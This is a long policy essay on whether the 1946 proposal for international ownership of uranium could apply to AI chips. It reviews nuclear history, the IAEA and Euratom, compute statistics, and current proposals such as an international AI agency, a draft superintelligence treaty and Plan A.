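# How AI Compute Differs from Uranium and Plutonium as an Object of International Custody

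## Fissile material, AI chips and the meaning of custody

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear explosion, and consists chiefly of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. AI compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Both are hard-to-produce physical inputs to a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and run every plant that could turn it into a bomb. No such body was created, but some people now want something similar for AI chips. Whether the idea suits chips depends on how similar the two resources are and on what "custody" means, since the word covers several quite different arrangements.

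### Uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation; the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight, so modern plants separate them gradually by passing uranium gas through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to a uranium bomb. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and ordinary power reactors use fuel of 3.5 to 5%. At 20% or more, it counts as highly enriched. Weapons-grade uranium is typically 90% or more uranium-235, though a skilled builder with enough material could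 in principle use anything above 20%.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained plutonium made this way.

Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 explode only in sufficient quantity. When a nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus or escape through the surface of the lump. In a small lump, most of them escape and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. At the critical mass, enough neutrons stay inside to sustain the reaction. For a bare sphere, that mass is roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235 or about 10 kilograms of plutonium-239. Bomb designers can use less because they compress the metal and surround it with material that reflects neutrons back.

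The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a related figure called the "significant quantity": the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) notes that the figure for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the material further. At exactly 20% enrichment, that is 375 kilograms of uranium metal.

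Some analysts think these numbers are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be reduced by a factor of about eight. That would put the threshold for plutonium near one kilogram. Both sides assume that a threshold can be set in kilograms, and they disagree about how high it should be.

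### Chips, data centres and the world stock

An AI chip is a high-performance processor built for data centres and suited to the arithmetic that large AI models need. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A data centre holds thousands of them, along with the power, cooling and cabling that let them work as one machine.

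The chips do two kinds of work. In training, they run a vast amount of data through a model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question, write code or do another task. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

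Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute by the 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold.

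*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if it takes six. The total sold is much larger now, and would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026 if it grew 2.6-fold over the year. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), some 60 large sites accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. This supports the larger figure only loosely, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

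Most of this capacity is in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China's share is larger, at about 18%, when measured by number of chips, because Chinese buyers rely more on less powerful chips.

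Ownership is just as concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the 10% for compute located in China, because it comes from sales estimates rather than customs records and leaves out smuggled chips.

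The companies that build the most advanced models mostly do not own the chips they use. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and Epoch AI found that both owned very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell computing time.

### Title, possession and control over use

Renting separates three elements of custody that ordinary ownership combines. Legal title is ownership of a thing, including the right to sell or lease it. Physical possession means having the thing in one's own building, under one's own guard. Control over use is the power to decide what the thing does. Someone who owns a car and keeps it in their garage has all three, but the AI industry routinely divides them among different parties.

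Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how far the division can go. It belongs to the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, in a deal that also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's work now runs on chips in xAI's building. Legal ownership can be even more complicated, because outside investors co-own some of xAI's data centres and some technology companies pledge theirs as collateral for loans. For this reason Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally and warns against reading its figures as a record of legal assets.

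International custody can mean that an international body owns a resource, physically holds it, or decides how others may use it. The 1946 proposal combined all three, but a weaker scheme could include only one. For example, a body could take title to every AI chip and lease them all back to their current operators without changing what the chips run. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 set a similar precedent in nuclear law. It made the European Atomic Energy Community the owner of civil fissile material in its member states, but left the right to use and consume that material with the companies that held it. A body could also have the power to approve or block each large training run without owning or holding any chips, which would restrict developers far more than a change of title. Anyone who claims that custody of chips is unworkable or dangerous therefore has to specify which of these powers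 they mean.

Under IAEA safeguards, a state or company owns the uranium, keeps it on its own premises and decides what to do with it, within the promises it has made. Safeguards give the IAEA none of these forms of custody. The operator keeps accounts of every batch. Inspectors check the accounts against the material, seal containers, install cameras and report anything missing. They have no right to remove the material and no say in how operators run their reactors. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for much less than custody, unless they want to give the new agency powers the IAEA lacks.

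### A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the most explicit comparison of the two technologies. It compares chip fabrication, which turns raw materials into chips, to uranium mining, which turns ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. It then compares training, which uses those chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability, to enrichment, which turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, can produce something harmless or harmful, and have stages that outsiders could monitor.

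The weak point of this scheme is that it puts the chip in the place of yellowcake. Yellowcake is changed by going through the enrichment plant, whereas a chip does not become part of the model it trains and can train another the next day. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the chip is where the process happens and that the process works on data. On that view, a single chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre an enrichment plant.

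| Nuclear side | Counterpart in the main mapping | Counterpart in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | Chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | None | A single chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model |

The correction matters for custody. A stock of highly enriched uranium is an amount, and dividing it by 25 kilograms gives a rough number of bombs. A stock of chips is a rate of work. How much training it can do depends on how long it runs:

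training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic speed for an H100. On 10,000 chips it takes between nine and ten months and produces the same model. A number of chips therefore can't serve as a threshold, as 8 kilograms does for plutonium, unless someone also specifies a period of time and a size of run. Enrichment plants are a better model for chips, because nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty there and think in terms of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

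Despite these differences, the 1946 idea can still apply to AI chips, because it covered dangerous plants as well as uranium. Chips are comparable to the plants, not the uranium. An international owner of AI chips would be like an owner of every enrichment plant that did not control the raw material (data) and whose product (a file of weights) could be easily copied.

### Which differences count

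Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz concluded that this objection overlooks much of the comparison's purpose. Some authors borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction to rival AI projects. Others look for warnings, including cases where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. Others cite the proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people have considered equally drastic measures before. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

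The selection probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case and works that make no recommendation for AI, so the 43 works included over-represent authors who had already found a use for it. A more important limit, which Hatz states outright, is that moving a policy directly from one field to the other does require close similarity. International ownership of chips, modelled on international ownership of uranium, is a direct transfer.

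Chips and uranium differ in many ways, most of which have no bearing on who should own either. A difference weakens the case for custody of chips only if custody depends on a property that uranium has and chips lack. For example, chips emit no radiation, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on detectors at ports to catch smuggled goods but matters little for one that relies on sales records from a few manufacturers. A difference can also strengthen the case, if chips have a property that custody needs and uranium lacks. Judging which differences matter requires knowing what international ownership was meant to achieve under the 1946 proposal, and which facts about uranium the proposal relied on.

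## The 1946 argument for international ownership of uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. About seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

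The five consultants began with the idea most people had at the time, which was that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security. In its place they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and lease safer material to everyone else. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

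1. Nobody can make a bomb or atomic power without uranium, and rich deposits of it occur only in special geological conditions. The problem therefore has boundaries.
2. Only a few activities are dangerous, and physical facts separate them from the safe ones.
3. Inspectors cannot make nationally run dangerous plants safe, because lawful and unlawful work in them look alike.
4. If only an international authority may own ore and run such plants, anyone else who does so is in violation, whatever their purpose.

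### Why uranium gave the problem boundaries

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report first argues that protecting the world against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if uranium were not special and people could soon expect to get atomic energy from "clay or iron or some other common material". An authority couldn't own all the clay in the world, or treat everyone who dug some up as a suspect.

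The board then gave a physical reason why this would not happen. Only the very lightest and the very heaviest atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale. The lightest release it by fusing, as in the sun, but this requires temperatures of many millions of degrees, which the board did not expect anyone to sustain on Earth in the foreseeable future. The heaviest release it by splitting, and uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going. The board was wrong about fusion, as the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Its conclusion about uranium still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

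The board also wanted the authority to control thorium, a metal slightly more abundant than uranium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but someone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use it to make more bomb material. Perfect control of uranium would have been enough in principle, but the board expected some uranium to leak through any real system, and controlling thorium would provide a margin for error.

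The board wanted arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two" and did not say that uranium would be indispensable forever. It thought that adding a new material to a working system would be easier than starting the system. It also noted that uranium and thorium had little commercial use at the time, so an international owner would displace few existing businesses. Contrary to the board's hopes, prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it, as Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress.

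### Separating dangerous plants from safe ones

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. These problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into a weapon. This put four kinds of work on the dangerous list:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
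- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Everything else could stay in national or private hands. Doctors and scientists could use radioactive tracers without limit. Universities could run small reactors that held too little material for a bomb and produced no significant amount of it. An installation qualified if, with little supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operator intended.

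The board needed this division between safe and dangerous work for political as well as technical reasons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report says that if security required the agency to have "a total monopoly as to all aspects of atomic energy", the disadvantages might make effective internationalisation impossible. Such a monopoly would change American industry for the worse, and people who resented its restrictions might stop supporting the security purpose behind them. It would also create, to a lesser degree, the suspicion and deceit that the board expected from a system of inspectors. The board thought it could avoid these problems only because so much useful work was safe.

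The people who proposed international ownership conceded that a resource could not be put under an international monopoly merely because some of its uses were dangerous. The monopoly also had to be narrow enough for people to live with, and how narrow it could be depended on physics.

### Denaturing

The most valuable activity classed as safe was generating electric power, and it was safe only if "denaturing" worked. Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing in something that spoils it for bombs but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. The authority would make the material in its own plants, denature it, and lease it to national or private power companies. To make bombs from the fuel in one such reactor, a government would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, separate out the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The board thought that might take two or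 three years and yield only a small number of bombs.

Even on these assumptions, the authority's monopoly on dangerous reactors would have given it roughly half of the world's atomic power, because every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel. Without denaturing, power reactors would have failed the board's test of safety and the authority would have had to run them all, which is close to the total monopoly the board had warned against.

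The board acknowledged that removing a denaturant would take serious engineering but not a plant as large as the wartime ones, and that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable. Others were more sceptical. In *The Baruch Plan*, his June 1946 speech presenting the American plan to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. The UN commission would permit national work with denatured fuel only if the process proved feasible. About 25 years later, Wu found that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice.

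Denaturing partly works for uranium, because low-enriched uranium is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238. But some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium as the fuel burns, so the reactor produces a different bomb material. Plutonium has no equally good denaturant. Plutonium-240, which builds up in fuel left in a reactor for a long time, makes a bomb harder to design, but a competent designer can still make one.

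### Why inspection seemed hopeless

The claim that physical facts separate dangerous from safe work is consistent with the claim that lawful and unlawful work look alike, because the first compares different kinds of plant and the second concerns what happens inside a dangerous plant. Anyone can tell a hospital's supply of tracers from a reactor that makes plutonium, but it is much harder to tell whether the reactor's owner wants the plutonium for power stations or for bombs, because the two programmes are, in the board's words, "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course.

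An inspector in such a plant would have to judge intentions, which the board thought would require intolerable intrusion. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant then in use, to have any real hope of catching diversion. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also doubted that good scientists would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching.

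The board gave most weight to rivalry between nations. If each nation is allowed to run plants that could supply a bomb programme, each will suspect the others of planning one, and that suspicion gives each a reason to start a secret programme. Better inspection instruments would not remove that motive. The board called inspection a vital part of any system, but wanted to reduce the number of things inspectors had to check until the job became manageable.

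### Ownership as a way to simplify the evidence

An international monopoly was supposed to make violations easier to detect by changing what counts as one. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has learned almost nothing and must follow the ore through every later step to see what becomes of it. Under a monopoly, any mine not run by the international authority is itself a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report calls the opening of such a mine a "red light" and applies the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. If anyone but the authority builds one, other nations need not wait to find out what it is for.

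This reasoning does not strictly require ownership, because a treaty banning uranium mining and plutonium production would create the same signal. But the board also wanted the power, isotopes and research, so somebody had to be allowed to run the plants, and only an international operator could do so without alarming rival governments. International ownership let the board combine a ban on national activity with access to these benefits.

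For the signal to be useful, other governments also had to see it. The board admitted that a determined state could camouflage a single plant, but thought nobody could hide all of the facilities a secret programme would need: a mine, a refinery, an enrichment plant or reactor, and a weapons works. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore planned systematic inspection only for raw materials, with the authority's geologists continuously surveying the world.

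Technology has since weakened this part of the argument. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The board warned that this was "not a law of nature", and centrifuge plants have since proved it right. They are far smaller and use much less power, which makes them easier to hide. To keep up with such changes, the board proposed that the authority lead research, including research on bombs, so that it would be the first to know when the line between safe and dangerous had moved.

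The authority would have had no army capable of defending its property. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report accepts that a government could seize any plant on its own territory, and proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among nations so that none would gain much from a seizure. The board estimated that after seizing a plant, a state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. The scheme depended on this delay, because it would give other governments time to respond before the state could use the seized plants to arm itself.

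### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, describes enforcement as his one major change to the board's plan. Lilienthal's board had left out punishment because it considered that a political matter. Baruch wanted violators to face immediate and certain penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board opposed sanctions. They saw the plan as a warning system that would give other nations time to act, and believed that absolute security was unattainable.

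Baruch also retreated from ownership of ore, a change that matters more for custody. According to Wu, mining executives sought him out to argue against ownership, and one told him that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. A member of his team pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mining other metals and would never give up those mines. Baruch's speech therefore asked for "dominion" over uranium supplies and let the form of control depend on local geology and economics. He still proposed that the authority fully manage plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material and own everything they produced. By the end of 1946 the UN commission had moved further from ownership, reporting that the agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground.

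The Soviet Union rejected most of this. Five days after Baruch's speech Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty banning atomic weapons first, the destruction of all existing ones within three months, and a system of control afterwards. Under the American plan, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after control was working. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the agency interfere in the internal affairs of states. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, concludes that neither side changed its position at all in six months. On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The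 Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Wu faults the American planners for working out what control required technically while paying little attention to what the Soviet Union might accept. The criticism is fair, but a more tactful plan might well have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, notes that he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the board was right about uranium, and better illustrates the position of a country behind in a race, which would have had to stop before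 it caught up and trust the leader to disarm later.

### Inspection instead of ownership

Governments eventually built something close to the system the 1946 board had rejected. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive uranium and fissile material from national stockpiles and store it for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957, but it has mainly inspected material that others own rather than storing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

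Baruch called tight control of raw materials a keystone of his plan, but Wu observed in 1972 that IAEA inspectors concentrated on processing, using and reprocessing nuclear fuel rather than on mining and refining. The 1968 treaty allows a state to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, which preserves the ambiguity that worried the board. When Iran built enrichment plants and described them as civilian, no general rule prohibited national enrichment, and other governments argued for years about what Iran intended. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them, so inspection combined with diplomacy and alliances has achieved more than "no prospect of security".

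### Euratom's title without control

Unlike the IAEA, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) became a legal owner of fissile material. France pressed for this in the negotiations of 1955 to 1957. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, French negotiators argued that a supply monopoly would guarantee all members equal access and make control effective. They also hoped it would give the Community influence in nuclear affairs comparable to that of the two superpowers.

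Articles 86 to 91 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) give the Community few of the usual rights and risks of ownership. Article 86 makes it the owner of all "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that its members produce or import and that fall under its safeguards. Material set aside for defence is outside those safeguards, so the Community does not own the plutonium in French warheads. Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other rules. Articles 88 and 89 set up an account that credits the Community with the value of the material and debits the holder, but the holder keeps any later gain in value and bears any later loss. Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else, including reactors and enrichment plants, to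 national law.

The Community's legal title therefore gives it no control over the material and no gain or loss when its price changes. The limits on what a power company may do with its fuel come from the safeguards, the health rules and the Community's option to buy, and the treaty could have imposed all three on privately owned fuel.

When Britain left, Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* transferred ownership of fissile material on British territory from the Community to the people and companies that already had the unlimited right to use it. These operators kept their fuel and could use it as before.

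### The conditions that compute has to meet

To carry over to AI chips, the 1946 argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. **Boundaries.** Dangerous AI depends on chips that only a few identifiable sources can supply, and nothing common will replace them within a decade or two.
2. **A narrow monopoly.** Some kinds of chip or data centre are dangerous and others are safe whatever their operators intend, and the safe kinds can do most of the useful work.
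3. **Failure of inspection.** In the dangerous data centres, inspectors cannot reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they can, the board's main reason for preferring ownership disappears.
4. **A clear signal.** When someone outside the authority holds a large stock of chips or runs a large data centre, other governments can notice it and can rule out an innocent explanation.
5. **Time to respond.** A government that seizes the authority's chips needs something like a year to gain a decisive advantage from them, and other countries have comparable facilities on their own territory.
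6. **A competent owner.** The authority knows the technology at least as well as the people who might evade it, and can redraw the line between dangerous and safe when the technology changes.

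## What current proposals would place under international control

Most of the leading proposals for international control of AI would leave chips with the companies that own them now, and give outsiders some power to inspect the chips or stop them running. None would make a world body the owner of the world's chips, which is what the 1946 plan proposed for uranium.

Five proposals show the range of international control under discussion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to inspect data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into declared, monitored sites. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate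 chips and can halt them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries pool chips of their own. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who holds title | Who possesses the chips | Who decides their use | Who can stop them |
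|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plan (uranium and dangerous plants) | The international authority | The authority | The authority | The authority |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Companies | Companies | Companies, within national rules | National regulators |
| Draft agreement (2025) | Companies | Companies, in inspected sites | Companies, within treaty limits | US or Chinese inspectors, before a large training run; the two governments together, at any time |
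| Plan A (2026) | Companies | Companies, in audited sites | Companies, within joint US–Chinese rules | The United States and China |
| Oxford blueprint (2025) | Left to the founding states | National and shared centres | The partnership, for joint projects | The partnership, for its own projects only |
| MAGIC (2023) | Open for the consortium's chips; companies keep others | The consortium, for advanced AI | The consortium, for advanced AI | Member states, for everyone else's advanced AI |

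The 1946 plan combined common ownership with a monopoly. The Oxford blueprint includes some common ownership but no monopoly, since American and Chinese companies could still own far more chips than the partnership. MAGIC is the closest to the 1946 plan because it would give one international body a monopoly, though over an activity rather than the chips. Belfield proposes inspections modeled on the IAEA's and no change in ownership. The draft agreement and Plan A would also leave ownership unchanged, but they include powers to stop chips, which go well beyond inspection.

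### An agency that inspects

Belfield's scheme starts with national regulators. A company planning a training run above a set threshold, which several governments had put at around 10²⁶ FLOP when he wrote, would notify its own government and submit a risk assessment. Later it might also need permission to begin. The International AI Agency would write common standards for these national systems, check that states and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI to countries that have little AI of their own. Belfield models all three tasks on the IAEA's.

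The agency would begin monitoring by comparing what companies had promised in their published safety policies with what they did. It could then add remote checks of data centres. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors would enter data centres only at a later stage, to look for tampering.

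The agency could not halt a training run, but it would have leverage through a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulatory systems. A government that broke the rules would lose access to the next generation of chips, though it would keep those it already had.

Belfield gives two reasons for starting with so little. He wants the agency to promote advanced AI as well as make it safe, as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. He also thinks international agencies gain powers gradually. The IAEA's first safeguards, for example, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and became intrusive later. Beyond inspection, he proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities and eventually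 absorb rival projects. This would be much closer to custody, though with an alliance as custodian rather than an international agency.

Belfield argues that outsiders can watch a large training run much as they watch centrifuges, because it is a physical process. This is his answer to the objection the 1946 board would have raised, that inspectors cannot read intentions. He concedes that the scheme becomes much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many scattered sites, make huge data centres unnecessary.

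### Declared sites and a limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that nobody is on course to make superintelligence safe. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing models. It sets three bands for new training runs:

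- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned. This is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because many of them have open weights that no treaty could recall.

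The rules on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, whether in one building or linked by fast connections, would have to be in a facility that the host government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate all such groups, and would update a register of them every 90 days. Moving chips between sites would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Owners could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

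The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, an undeclared cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. The assumed speed favors a violator. At the more ordinary speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, reaching the ban would take five years. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

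The commentary on the draft says explicitly that governments need not take ownership of chips. A large data centre would stay where it is, keep the same owner, and accept inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a modest burden because cloud customers already work this way. They also mention that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Ownership would then pass to the US government rather than to an international body.

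International control would extend to how the chips are used. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would check what the chips were doing, and operators might have to rerun declared work to prove that they had described it truthfully. If the technical body could not verify a site, its chips would have to be switched off. The controls could include hardware that lets the council disable chips remotely. After a violation, the council could require a country to give up its AI hardware.

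These powers are limited against the two leading members, the United States and China, because the council acts by consensus and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. One American or Chinese inspector can therefore block a training run before it starts, but switching off chips in China would require China's agreement. If agreement cannot be reached, the draft allows countries to act on their own, including by force.

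The draft treaty would achieve much of what ownership was meant to achieve in 1946, while letting companies keep their property. A cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared site would be a violation whatever its purpose, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 proposal. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Together, these rules would serve as the "red light". New chips would also be monitored from the factory to a declared site, and the council could cap how many the world made each year.

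Scher and colleagues considered going further by destroying the chips. A country that broke the agreement would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but it might move quickly if it still had chips. They decided against destruction because running existing models is useful and because they believe inspectors can verify what chips are doing. They also considered two weaker measures, voluntary registration and tracking only newly made chips. They thought the first would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, and that the second would leave too many old chips unmonitored.

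### Plan A's joint regime

Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who wrote a small part of Plan A, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another essay on Alexander's blog, explains that the regime applies mainly to AI chips and leaves phones and laptops alone. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the proposal, tracked chips would sit in audited data centres that the plan calls "whitesites". Governments could see how these chips were being used. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes auctions of permits to add computing capacity. Such auctions presuppose private owners, since a regime that owned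 the chips would not need to sell permits to install them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also notes that American laboratories and data centres are private property and that a president would have to compel them to take part.

Under the plan, two governments, rather than an independent agency, would hold the power to stop chips. The data centres would be built so that compute could be disabled if the deal collapsed, and each country could destroy the other's but would lose its own by doing so. It is much less clear who would decide ordinary questions, such as whether a particular model may go ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, criticises the plan for having no decision procedures. This is a serious gap because the plan's main form of custody is control over use.

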